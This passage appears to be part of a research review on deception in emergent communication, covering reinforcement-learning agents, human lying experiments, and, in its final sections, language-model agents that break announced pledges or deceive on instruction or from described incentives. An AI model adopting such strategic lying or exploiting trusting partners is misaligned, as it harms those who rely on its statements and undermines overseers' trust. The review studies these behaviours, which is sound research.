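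Two agents that use the same learning rule can learn at different speeds. If the receiver always follows the symbols, choosing the better symbol earns the sender 0.41 more per round in scaled reward, averaged over the four games, while following them lowers the receiver's reward by 0.11. At equal probabilities, the sender's updates are therefore nearly four times as strong as those that would correct the receiver.

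The uncertain agent's noisy reading of f adds to the difficulty. Its behaviour without a channel also suggests that it was already learning the scaled rewards poorly. With σ = 2, the best rule for those rewards is to contribute only when the reading is above about 3.4. An agent following that rule would contribute in about 7%, 17%, 33% and 52% of rounds as f rises from 0.5 to 3.5. The trained agent contributed much more often, at rates close to those of the best rule for unscaled coins. Either training was too short or the scaling had less effect than its description implies. In both cases, the loss of 0.11 that should have corrected the agent had little influence even without messages.

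### The case for and against the listening bias

The listening bias could have blocked the correction altogether. With two actions, its term in the loss is −2 times the gap between the probability of contributing after the message and the probability after a blank. Suppose the agent contributes more often after the message, and treat its response to the blank as fixed. The expected step in its response to the message is then

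α · p(1 − p) · (Δ + 2λ_A)

where Δ is the average private return to contributing, on the scale used in training, and λ_A is the weight of the bias. The bias has the same effect as paying the agent 2λ_A for each contribution.

With Δ at −0.11, any weight above about 0.054 keeps contributions rising. A weight above 0.3 would favour contributing even after an exact observation that f is 0.5, where contributing lowers the scaled reward by 0.60. The bias would also explain why the uncertain agent's own reading stopped mattering, because a large enough bonus favours contributing after any reading, whereas reward alone should have made contributing less attractive after a low one.

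Results from the fully informed agents give this explanation some support. These agents trained with the same kind of bias, and opening the channel raised their contribution rate most at f = 1.5 (from 0.02 to 0.32), where the wrong action lowers the scaled reward by only 0.14. At f = 0.5, where it lowers the reward by 0.60, the rate rose only to 0.08. A moderate bonus would produce that pattern, but it would not explain why the rate fell only to 0.93 at f = 2.5, where the wrong action lowers the reward by just 0.10.

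There are also good reasons to think that the sender's reward mattered. The listening bias rewards keeping coins as much as contributing them. Yet in every game, the uncertain agent contributed at least 95% of the time on average across the training runs, which increased the informed agent's reward. A sender learning from reward would produce this pattern by settling on whichever symbol drew more contributions. But if there were only two symbols and the bias pushed the response to each up or down at random, both would go down in a quarter of the runs, and the average could not reach 95%. Either the agents had more symbols to choose from, or reward also helped to shape the receiver's responses.

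The two-player runs with a mixture model and those with DQN agents also included the bias but produced little or no exploitation. The DQN comparison is weaker evidence, because the same term may act differently when added to a network that estimates payoffs than to one that chooses actions.

The most likely explanation is that the sender's reward determined which way its messages pushed the receiver, and that the listening bias helped keep the receiver responding after its own losses should have weakened the response. Orzan and colleagues used the bias in every condition with a channel, so their results don't show that reward alone is enough. A direct test would be to train the agents as before, then set the weights of both biases to zero and continue training. If the uncertain agent kept contributing at low f for many more epochs, reward would be enough to sustain the exploitation. It might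 not be enough to start it, since agents without a listening bias may never begin to use the channel.

### A receiver that always keeps up

Calvano and colleagues study a receiver that, unlike a slow one, always knows the sender's current policy. They use Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver to choose a number that exceeds the true state by a bias b. The state is one of K equally spaced values between 0 and 1. After each message, the receiver chooses the average of the states in which the sender would have sent it, weighted by their probabilities. The receiver does not try to influence what the sender learns.

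The sender uses Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with a table in place of a network. The table holds an estimated payoff for each combination of state and message. After sending message m in state x and earning u, it updates one entry:

Q(x, m) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, m) + α · u

It then picks messages with higher estimates more often. A temperature parameter sets how strongly it favours the one with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε, it ignores the table and sends a random message to keep exploring.

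Calvano and colleagues prove that if such a sender settles on a policy, that policy must be close to an equilibrium of the game. They also prove that when the conflict of interest b is larger than 1/(2(K − 1)), the sender has zero probability of settling near any equilibrium if exploration and temperature end up small enough. With K = 21 states, the threshold is 0.025. Together, the theorems mean that under these conditions the messages never stop changing.

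The reason is easiest to see with b = 0.1. In the most informative equilibrium of the continuous game, the receiver answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, and the sender needs no other message. While exploring, a learning sender still occasionally sends the other messages, equally often in every state, so the receiver answers them with the overall average, 0.5. When the state is 0.4, the sender wants 0.5 but would get 0.65 by sending "high", so it learns to send one of the unused messages instead, and the equilibrium breaks down. If the sender instead spreads each group of states over several messages so that every message is used, any small difference between those messages grows, and that arrangement breaks down too.

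The simulations used 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, with 1,000 runs of ten million rounds each. Every run ended in a cycle. The sender pooled the highest states under one or more stable messages. Below a cut-off it came close to revealing each state, but the message it used for each one kept changing, in a pattern Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. In each of these states the sender learned to use the message of a higher state, and in the higher states it switched to other messages so that the receiver would not confuse them with the lower ones. The message once used for the lowest state fell out of use, so the receiver's response to it drifted back to the average. The sender then started using that message again in states near the middle.

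Both players nevertheless did better, on average, than in the best equilibrium. As in the static game, a code that gives the receiver more information helps both. In an equilibrium, the sender must have no reason to change its code, which limits how precise the code can be. The cycling sender always has a reason to change its code, but the receiver adjusts before the sender has finished changing one message.

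Exploration has mixed effects. When interests agree, it helps communication start, because a small accidental link between a message and a state brings more reward and so grows stronger, as it did with the urns. In 1,000 runs that began with babbling, the final policies achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the benefit of full information.

Exploration also prevented full honesty. The sender occasionally sends the message for a low state by accident when the state is higher, so the receiver answers that message with a number slightly closer to 0.5. The sender can correct for this by reporting a more extreme state, which leads to pooling near 0 and 1. Even runs that began with a fully honest code lost it. Reducing the exploration temperature very slowly nearly always led to full honesty when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, slower reduction left the sender with a worse final payoff,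 so a designer who doesn't know whether interests agree can't choose one schedule that is best in both cases.

The inflated messages in this model don't deceive the receiver, because it always knows the current code. The theorems also cover a receiver that has to learn, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. For a slower receiver, Calvano and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the sender will overreact to outdated responses, so that its messages become more extreme or collapse into babbling. The uncertain agent in the public goods game was in the slower receiver's position, since it could not observe the sender's policy and its own losses had only a weak effect on its behaviour.

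### Two learners without a listening bias

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both sides learn. Each is a simple reinforcement learner with no memory of earlier rounds. The main version has 6 states, 6 messages and 11 possible answers, and the sender's bias ranges from 0 to 0.5. Neither side gets a bonus for signalling or listening.

In 1,000 runs at each bias, the agents nearly always ended at or close to a Nash equilibrium. The messages carried less information as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, play settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next best, and the agents babbled only when there was no other equilibrium. More exploration brought them closer to the most informative outcome. Having extra messages available did no harm, because the sender learned not to use them.

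That last detail probably explains why these agents settled into stable behavior when Calvano and colleagues' sender could not. In their model, the receiver's answer to an unused message is always close to 0.5, which gives the sender a reason to send one in some states. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns its answers from experience, and its answers to unused messages happened to give the sender no reason to send them.

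In most of these simulations, reward alone produced messages that helped both sides despite the conflict. In the one exception, Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones, and the receiver earned less than it would have under babbling while the sender earned more. They write that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver even where theory rules this out. They say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver had several equally good answers to choose from.

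The limited set of answers may have contributed. With the probabilities used, the average state is 1/3. If the 11 answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the receiver's best uninformed guess is 0.3, but choosing 0.4 increases its average squared error by only about 0.003. A receiver that learns from noisy experience could easily drift to 0.4, which would benefit a sender rewarded for higher answers. The effect would then be small and depend on how the game rounds the answers. Even so, it is the clearest sign in these experiments that messages can leave a receiver worse off when both sides learn from reward alone.

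Earlier work suggested that such losses should be hard to sustain. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguished communication from manipulation and revisited a negotiation game in which independent agents had failed to learn to communicate. Communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. The uncertain agent in the public goods game, however, kept responding to its partner even though it earned less with the channel than without it. If communication generally requires mutual benefit, something other than the uncertain agent's reward must have kept it listening, most likely the listening bias.

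### A receiver that stops learning

A receiver that no longer learns can't correct itself. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) deliberately created this situation in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots on a grid. In two of their three tasks, six robots earned rewards for entering cells that no robot had visited. One of these was a split version, in which only cells on the right-hand side counted. In the third task, 16 robots had to reach assigned goals without blocking one another.

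Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team whose members shared what they observed. They then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they let the others resume training. The table gives average returns for the self-interested robot and each of its teammates.

| Task | Self-interested robot, no messages | With messages | After the team resumes learning | Teammate, no messages | With messages | After the team resumes learning |
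|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested robot's return by 128%, 229% and 112%. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative robot's observations from its messages. The network produced false maps when it was given the self-interested robot's messages, misrepresenting which cells that robot had covered. The false messages also distorted the other robots' internal estimates of which cells the team had already visited.

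These messages were false under the code that the cooperative robots had established before the self-interested one arrived. This makes the case for deception stronger than in the public goods experiment, where the symbols had no documented earlier, honest use. The self-interested robot's reward only left out the other robots' rewards, and it included no incentive specifically for lying or harming the team. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the grid so that the robots no longer competed for cells, messages made no difference to performance.

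However, the self-interested robot learned from more than its reward. Its messages were lists of numbers fed directly into the other robots' networks, and its learning rule used those networks to calculate how each small change in a message would change the others' actions. A sender that uses REINFORCE with discrete symbols has to discover these effects by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows how far a sender with this extra information can exploit a fixed receiver. A sender with only its reward to learn from would probably learn more slowly.

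Once the team resumed learning, the self-interested robot earned less in all three tasks than it had without messages, and its teammates recovered most or all of their loss. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so the recovery shows only that receivers can learn to cope with a deceiver that has stopped learning. A deceiver that kept adapting to them might do better.

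### Misleading a learner without a message

In all these cases a receiver could protect itself by learning to ignore the messages. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, describe a kind of manipulation that leaves nothing to ignore. Their players choose quantities, such as how much of a shared resource to use, and try to keep their costs low. A player sees only its own cost. To learn which way to move, it adds a small random nudge to its current choice, observes the cost, and adjusts:

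x₁ ← x₁ − η · (n/δ) · J₁ · μ₁

Here μ₁ is the direction of player 1's nudge, δ is its size, J₁ is the resulting cost, η is the step size and n is the number of quantities the player chooses. A single adjustment is very noisy, but the average over many nudges follows the slope of player 1's cost, as long as player 2's actions are unrelated to player 1's nudges.

Suppose player 2 gets a leaked signal about each nudge and moves in step with it. Whenever player 1 tries using more of the resource, player 2 uses more as well, and the extra congestion raises player 1's cost. Player 1's rule attributes the whole increase to its own move. Instead of the true slope ∇₁J₁, it follows

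∇₁J₁ + c · Γᵀ · ∇₂J₁

where c is how strongly player 2 copies the signal, Γ describes how well the signal tracks the nudge on average, and ∇₂J₁ is the effect of player 2's actions on player 1's cost.

Tang and colleagues prove that learning then settles near a different point from the ordinary Nash equilibrium, provided that c is not too large. When the ordinary equilibrium lies inside the range of allowed choices, the point moves if the added term is not zero at that equilibrium. If the resulting shift in player 1's choices also affects player 2's cost, player 2 can lower that cost by choosing the right c. The signal can be noisy and can fail to arrive in some rounds.

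Their numerical example has two shared resources, c = 0.8, and a noisy signal that arrives in 75% of rounds. Player 1's use of the resources falls from 0.67 to about 0.48 for one and from 2 to about 1.44 for the other, because its rule has exaggerated the cost of using more. Player 2's use rises slightly, and its cost falls by about 1.15. By the same cost formulas, player 1's cost rises by about 0.77.

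Further training doesn't remove this loss, because the error enters every adjustment and more rounds only bring player 1 closer to the shifted point. The loss disappears if something, such as a one-round delay, breaks the link between the leaked signal and the current nudge.

The mechanism does not explain the public goods result. In that game, both agents act at the same time, so the informed agent doesn't see its partner's random choice before making its own. The uncertain agent's reward therefore pushes it in the right direction on average, even if the push is weak or the listening bias outweighs it. If an informed agent could predict its partner's exploration, closing the message channel would no longer be enough to stop it distorting what its partner learns.

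## Informed and uninformed people in the same kind of game

Unlike a small network that learns only from coins, people may have a reason to prefer a true message to a false one, and they understand the words they exchange. Economists have tested what difference this makes by paying people to play public goods games in which players have private information about the return.

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, ran the experiment closest to the agents' one. Two players each start a round with 40 points, which they either contribute or keep. The return s is low (0), intermediate (0.75) or high (1.5), with equal probability. A contribution earns the contributor 40 × s points and the partner 80 × s points. The informed player sees s, while the uninformed player knows only its three possible values. In the versions with messages, the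 uninformed player receives one message before choosing but does not see what the informed player contributes.

| Return | Contributor's private return | Partner's gain | Change in the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Intermediate | −10 | +60 | +50 |
| High | +20 | +120 | +140 |

### How a middling return hides behind a good one

With no message, an uninformed player who cares only about points should keep them, because the private return averages −10 over the three states. If the player learns only that the return isn't low, the average rises to +5 and contributing becomes the better choice.

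This allows what Serra-Garcia and colleagues call an influential equilibrium, in which messages change what the listener does. The informed player sends one message when the return is intermediate or high and another when it is low. The listener contributes after the first message, losing 10 points in the intermediate state and gaining 20 in the high one. The informed player contributes only when the return is high. In the intermediate state, the informed player therefore keeps 40 points and receives 60 from the listener's contribution, for a total of 100, while the listener ends with 30.

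The arrangement works because the low return in the table is zero, so a partner's contribution then brings the informed player nothing and there is no reason to encourage one. In the four-state game, the sender gains a coin from its partner's contribution even at f = 0.5, so it can't be trusted to reserve the encouraging symbol for the other three games. If the low return in the human game were slightly above zero, an informed player who cared only about points would likewise send the encouraging message in all three states, and the listener would do better to ignore it.

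Even at exactly zero, the informed player is only indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the return is low. Serra-Garcia and colleagues therefore assume that lying causes the liar a small discomfort, ε, which makes honesty strictly better in that case. The assumption also rules out babbling. If the listener ignored every message, lying would bring discomfort and no gain, so all informed players would tell the truth, and the listener would then have a reason to pay attention.

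A penalty for lying would also restore communication in the four-state game. Suppose the sender can say only whether f is above 2, and each lie costs it the equivalent of 2 coins. A successful lie brings in 1 coin at f = 0.5, so the sender tells the truth there, but 3 coins at f = 1.5, so it lies. A receiver with no reading of its own then hears "above 2" in three of the four games and gains a coin on average by contributing in those games. Any penalty between 1 and 3 coins gives the same result, and a higher one makes the sender honest in every game.

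### What the informed players did

Participants at Tilburg University played 21 rounds, changing partners every round. The computer also redrew the roles each round, so everyone gained experience of both. In one version, the informed player had to name one of the three returns. In another, the informed player chose between "I contribute" and "I do not contribute". Two other versions had no messages, and in one of these the uninformed player saw the informed player's contribution before choosing. Serra-Garcia and colleagues report results from rounds 11 to 21, because informed players were still learning how to play the intermediate state before then.

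| | No messages | Talk about the return | Talk about own contribution | Contribution visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player contributes when the return is intermediate | 13% | 14% | 33% | 81% |
| Informed player is truthful when the return is intermediate | – | 20.6% | 41.1% | – |
| Uninformed player contributes after encouragement | 39% (no message) | 61% | 53% | 88% |
| Informed player's average payoff | 73.2 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 89.7 |
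| Uninformed player's average payoff | 78.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 95.4 |

"Encouragement" here means "the return is high", "I contribute" or a visible contribution.

In the intermediate state, informed players kept their points 86% of the time when their messages were about the return and 67% of the time when their messages were about their own contribution. Theory that assumes a slight aversion to lying predicts that they would always keep them in both versions. Players mostly lied about the return as predicted, calling an intermediate return high in 75% of cases. When the return was low, they admitted it in 78% of their messages. The false messages in that state are harder to explain, because the sender could not gain from them.

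When the message was "the return is high", the true return was high 49% of the time, intermediate 45% and low 6%, so contributing was still the better choice by about 3 points. Listeners contributed 61% of the time, well above the 39% without messages but far below the 100% that theory predicts. The trained uncertain agent made the opposite mistake of contributing too readily.

Listeners were surprisingly generous to honest partners. After "the return is intermediate", they contributed 53% of the time, although doing so lost them about 9 points on average. Against a purely selfish listener, calling an intermediate return high would bring in a contribution worth 60 points that the truth would not. Here it only raised the chance of a contribution from about 53% to 61%, a gain of roughly 5 points. Many people therefore seem to have lied for very little gain, though this estimate is rough because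 honest reports of an intermediate return were uncommon.

The uninformed players earned almost the same on average with messages about the return as without messages, whereas the trained uncertain agent earned less with a channel. In the influential equilibrium, the pair would earn 92% of the greatest possible total, compared with 61% when neither player can signal. Pairs actually earned about 75% with either kind of message and 73% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Letting the uninformed player see the contribution raised the figure to 89%.

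### Why talk about one's own contribution was more honest

Serra-Garcia and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that some people have a substantial lying cost and avoid lies when honesty would lose them few points. A player who says "I contribute" in the intermediate state can make it true by contributing, which lowers their payoff from 100 to 90. A player who has to name the return can avoid lying only by calling it intermediate. A selfish listener would then keep the points, and the speaker would get 40 instead of 100. Someone with a lying cost between 10 and 60 points would therefore tell the truth about the contribution but lie about the return.

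The second explanation is that "I contribute" sounds like a promise, and that people dislike breaking promises more than they dislike misstating facts.

A follow-up treatment separated the two explanations. Informed players first chose their contribution and then sent "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". They could still avoid a lie by giving up 10 points, but the message now reported a past choice. If the 10 points explained the earlier behavior, they should have contributed about as often as before. Instead, their contribution rate in the intermediate state fell from 33% to 17.6%, close to the 14% found when messages were about the return. Yet in 88% of cases they said they had contributed.

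This favours the promise explanation, though not decisively. The difference between 33% and 17.6% has a one-sided p-value of 0.06, so a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 17 if the wording had no effect. The number of available messages does not seem to explain the drop. Informed players contributed 23% of the time in the intermediate state when they had only two messages about the return, and 14% when they had three, but the difference was not significant.

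### Messages that are vague but true

People who dislike lying can also hide an awkward fact by being vague. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters studied this with the same payoffs in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010 working paper; journal version 2011). In their experiment, the uninformed player always saw the informed player's contribution as well as the message. In the intermediate state, the informed player therefore had a reason to contribute, since the partner might copy the contribution, but also a reason to hide that the return was only intermediate.

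When messages had to name a single return, informed players called an intermediate return high 63% of the time. When they could also name several returns or send a blank message, this fell to 28%, and they often left the message blank or said that the return was "intermediate or high". The latter statement is true, and it can hide an intermediate return if players with a high return use it too. But when the return was high, 78% of messages said exactly that. Hearing "intermediate or high" therefore suggested that the return was not high, because a player with a high return would probably have said "high".

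The listeners seem to have missed this. Informed players contributed and sent "intermediate or high" in 15 rounds. By the published frequencies, the return was intermediate in ten of these, low in three and high in two. Copying the contribution lost the listener 12 points on average, yet listeners copied it about 71% of the time. Serra-Garcia and colleagues seem too harsh in counting responses to blank messages as a similar failure, because when the informed player contributed and sent a blank message, the return was high often enough that copying gained the listener about 2 points.

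It is also unclear whether the vague words misled anyone. When only exact messages were available, listeners who saw a contribution copied it 84% of the time after "high" and 33% of the time after "intermediate". When vague messages were also available, the rate after "intermediate" rose to 74%, even though that word was as clear as before. The listeners had apparently stopped paying attention to the messages and were following the contribution they saw. If so, the messages did not deceive them by Sobel's definition, although the listeners still overlooked useful information.

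### When everyone has a noisy signal

The informed player in these experiments knows the return exactly. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2021) instead gave every player an imperfect signal. The proof and most of the figures below are from their 2018 working paper of the same title.

Three players have one token each, and each token contributed pays every player either 1.1 tokens or nothing, with equal probability. Each player privately sees a signal, "high" or "low", that is correct 80% of the time. Each then sends the others one of those two words and decides whether to contribute. A player with a high signal and no other information expects 0.88 tokens back from contributing one, so a selfish player should keep it. If all three signals are high and everyone reports honestly, the expected return rises to 1.08 tokens, so even a selfish player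 should contribute.

Cox and Stoddard prove by contradiction that no equilibrium allows messages to produce contributions:

1. Suppose messages do carry information and sometimes lead to contributions. Hearing "high" must then raise the other players' estimates of the return, so they contribute at least as often after "high" as after "low", and in some cases more often.
2. Consider a player with a low signal. The signal may be wrong, in which case each extra contribution from the others is worth 1.1 tokens to this player. If it is right, their contributions do this player no harm.
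3. This player therefore gains on average by saying "high". Everyone with a low signal would do the same, so "high" would carry no information, which contradicts the first step.

Without informative messages, even a player with a high signal expects to lose by contributing, so nobody does. The same holds over a fixed number of rounds. Nobody contributes in the last round, so players gain nothing from building a good reputation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

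Informed players in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues could be certain that the return was zero, in which case they lost nothing by being honest. Here, a player with a low signal can always gain by lying, like the informed agent in the four-state game. In both cases, theory predicts that the messages will have no effect.

Instead, the participants' messages were truthful 98% of the time after a high signal and 89% after a low one, and 75 of the 96 people told the truth in all ten rounds. Honesty did not decline towards the end, even though everyone knew which round was the last. Listeners also believed the messages. Among players with low signals, 16% contributed when there were no messages. The rate was about 55 percentage points higher when both partners said "high", according to Cox and Stoddard's *Online Appendix* (2020).

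Most decisions (83.5%) followed a majority rule, under which a player contributes if at least two of the three pieces of information (the player's own signal and the two messages) are high. This rule is too generous for a selfish player. If everyone is honest, two high signals and one low one give an expected return of 0.88, the same as a single high signal, so the contributor loses even though the group gains. Messages therefore helped partly because people were already willing to contribute at some cost to themselves.

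### How much a lie was worth

To calculate the gain from a lie, Cox and Stoddard assume that the other two players are honest and follow the majority rule. A player with a low signal can then change their decisions only if one of them has a high signal and the other a low one. Saying "high" makes both contribute, while saying "low" makes both keep their tokens. The expected gain is

0.2 × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) × (2 × 1.1) ≈ 0.141

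The first factor is the chance that the return is high despite the low signal, the second is the chance that the others' signals differ, and the third is the value of two contributions. The lie raises the player's expected payoff by 14.1% of the one-token endowment.

Cox and Stoddard then made lying more attractive in two ways. In one version, they moved the possible returns closer together, to 0.3 and 0.8, so that a partner's contribution was worth something in both states. In the other, they reduced the signals' accuracy to 70%, which made a low signal more likely to be wrong and the other two signals more likely to differ.

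| Version | Possible returns | Signal accuracy | Gain from a lie, share of endowment | Change in truthfulness after a low signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 or 1.1 | 80% | 14.1% | – |
| Smaller range | 0.3 or 0.8 | 80% | 25.6% | about −17 points |
| Weaker signals | 0 or 1.1 | 70% | 27.7% | about −11 points |

People lied more in both new versions, and messages improved their decisions less. But lying increased more in the version where liars gained slightly less from it, so profit can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that lies did less harm in the version with the smaller range. A listener who contributed there when the return was low lost 0.7 tokens instead of 1, and Cox and Stoddard cite earlier experiments by Uri Gneezy in which people lied more when the lie cost the listener less.

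A later experiment also fits the calculation poorly. *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, de Geest and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 3, 7 and 21. A bigger group has more people to sway, but one message is less likely to decide the majority. Truthfulness after a low signal was 79% in groups of 3 and 75% in groups of 7 and 21. Based on the calculated gain from a lie, which is 32.6% of the endowment in a group of 3, 43.1% with 7 and 23.9% with 21, honesty should have been lowest in groups of 7 and highest in groups of 21. Cox and colleagues suggest that people think more about how many others they could sway than about the chance that their message will be decisive. Messages still improved decisions in groups of every size, and helped larger groups more.

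### What people bring that the trained agents lack

The honesty in Cox and Stoddard's game is good evidence that many people are averse to lying, because every player with a low signal could expect to gain by it. This aversion is limited, since players lied more when lying paid more. The informed agent has no such aversion, and a designer who wanted to add one would first have to decide what each symbol should mean.

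A person who promises to contribute by saying "I contribute" creates a reason to do so a moment later, but the informed agent's reward gives it no such reason to act in line with its messages.

People also become suspicious, and they can react to a single betrayal, whereas the uncertain agent adjusts only gradually. Cox and Stoddard looked for players who said "high", were not contradicted by both partners, and then kept their token. When a majority of the information was high, people who had seen a partner do this in an earlier round had 77% lower odds of contributing, or 68% lower in the version with the smaller range. With weaker signals, the drop was not statistically significant. These are correlations, but they fit a finding by Serra-Garcia and colleagues that uninformed players contributed less after hearing a lie about a partner's contribution. They found no such effect for lies about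 the return.

Cox and Stoddard's players were all equally uncertain, so their game is closer to the agents' symmetric condition, in which Orzan and colleagues also found that messages supported cooperation. Informed players at Tilburg misreported an intermediate return about 79% of the time, while Cox and Stoddard's players misreported a low signal 11% of the time. Exact knowledge may not explain this difference, because the stakes also differed. Against a selfish listener, the Tilburg lie was worth 60 points, or 1.5 times the endowment, compared with 14% of the endowment in Cox and Stoddard's original game. Neither experiment changed how unequal the players' knowledge was while keeping the payoffs fixed.

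The people also had advantages that the agents lacked. They read the payoff rules before playing, and after each round they learned the true return and what the other players had done. The Tilburg players took turns at being informed, so anyone who lied in one round could be lied to in the next. The agents kept the same roles throughout training and had far more rounds to learn what worked. The people played for about an hour, and some might have lied more with longer practice.

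Another result suggests that people's honesty depends on how they choose their messages. In an additional treatment with 24 people, Cox and Stoddard asked each player to decide in advance which message to send after a high signal and which after a low one, just as a trained agent's policy fixes its responses in advance. These players were substantially less truthful than those who saw a signal before choosing a message.

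## Language-model agents that know more than their partners

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions. Two such models already share a language when they start a game with messages, so one can make a false statement in its first message. In the public goods experiment, the agents' symbols had to acquire a meaning before the agents could use them to mislead anyone. Pretraining also makes a model's partner somewhat willing to believe what it reads, even though the partner may have no experience with this sender to justify that trust.

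Language-model agents can deceive for three reasons. The prompt, the text that sets up an agent's task, may instruct it to deceive. Or the prompt may describe a game in which sending false messages is advantageous, without telling the agent to send them. Or further training on a reward may teach the model to deceive. The small networks in the public goods experiment learned from reward, but most experiments with language models test instructions or described incentives.

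### Deception on instruction

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used explicit instructions. Four copies of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, played 30 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent either harvests apples, which the harvesters split, or cleans up waste, which earns it nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners can hold it steady. If too much waste builds up, the apples stop growing.

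A hidden line in each agent's prompt made it neutral (interested only in its own payoff), benevolent or deceptive. The deceptive version told the agent to mislead the others for its own benefit. All four agents knew the rules and saw what each had done in earlier rounds, so only their intentions were hidden. These are the average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

| The other three agents | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, with messages | Each of the others, no messages | Each of the others, with messages |
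|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Messages roughly doubled the deceiver's payoff and reduced each other agent's by more than a third, but the group's total still rose by about a tenth. Similarly, in the two-player public goods experiment, messages raised the pair's combined payoff but lowered the uncertain agent's.

The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other three agents cleaned in 71–78% of rounds when agents could send messages, up from 62–63% when they couldn't. The false pledges may not account for the whole increase, because the other three could also message each other. Mixed groups of neutral and benevolent agents, with no deceiver, earned less with messages because they cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. Blocking only the deceiver's messages would show how much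 they contributed to the increase.

The neutral agents had an incentive to deceive, but they never pledged to clean in a round when they harvested. Without messages, a neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03 a round while they earned 1.72; with messages, it earned 1.50 and they earned 2.39. In this model, the channel made a self-interested agent less exploitative.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of intent in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not reveal which promises to cooperate they meant to break, but a classifier applied to the network's internal activity identified these promises perfectly. However, that activity came from the point where the agent was declaring its action, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect that the agent was about to write down rather than an intention to deceive.

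### Deception from a described incentive

Other models made false announcements without being told to deceive. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. One of the games was a public goods game in which each agent contributed between 0 and 5 tokens. Everyone knew all the payoffs, so again only intentions were hidden.

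In the first round of the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 departed from their announcements 97–100% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 1% by the ninth round, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell to 8% by the tenth. Llama 4 Maverick's rate stayed between 83% and 91% throughout.

These figures count every mismatch between announcement and action, including harmless ones. Another game was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Llama 4 Maverick's announcements in this game were false 98% of the time, mostly because it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Players in its groups earned 2.99 each per round, compared with 2.00 when everyone orders the expensive dish.

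A falling deception rate does not necessarily mean more cooperation either. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the diner's dilemma together, both ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they announced their real choice.

In the groups that broke their announcements most often, the private plans described the deviation beforehand in more than 90% of cases. This is more direct evidence of intent than the small networks could provide. The design may have encouraged these planned deviations, though, because the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. The private plans are also only generated text, and may not reflect how the model reached its decisions.

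In groups that mixed different models, an agent that readily believed the others could earn far less than they did. One Llama agent among four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and the others ordered the expensive one whatever the Llama agent announced. The Llama agent earned less when it heard more announcements. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 when it spoke first and 0.23 when it spoke last. The gap between the Llama agent and its partners lasted all ten rounds, although every agent saw the results and rated the others' trustworthiness after each round. In the public goods game the gap was much smaller, at most 0.45.

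Two other studies compared agents with and without explicit permission to deceive. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used a game about sustaining a shared environment, in which agents declared what they would do next. Their declarations were false 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. Some of these agents may have changed their minds after declaring, so the 44% may overstate deceit, but the increase is still evidence that permission had an effect. In the bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived even without explicit permission. Permission made them fabricate more but did not help them win more often.

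Permission therefore increases deception in models that already deceive without it. With an incentive alone, results ranged from no false pledges by neutral Gemma agents to false announcements in almost every first round by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The studies used different games and prompts as well as different models, so these rates do not measure how honest each model is in general.

### When one agent holds the map

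No agent in these games knew more about the payoffs than another. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unequal information directly, with two simulated drones that explored a grid. Each cell had a hidden value of −1, 0, 1 or 2. In every round, a coordinator named four target cells and gave their true values to only one drone. This informed drone reported the cells and their values to its partner, which had no map and could not check the report. The partner chose a cell first, and the informed drone then chose one of the remaining cells. Each drone's objective was to maximise the team's total score first and its own score second.

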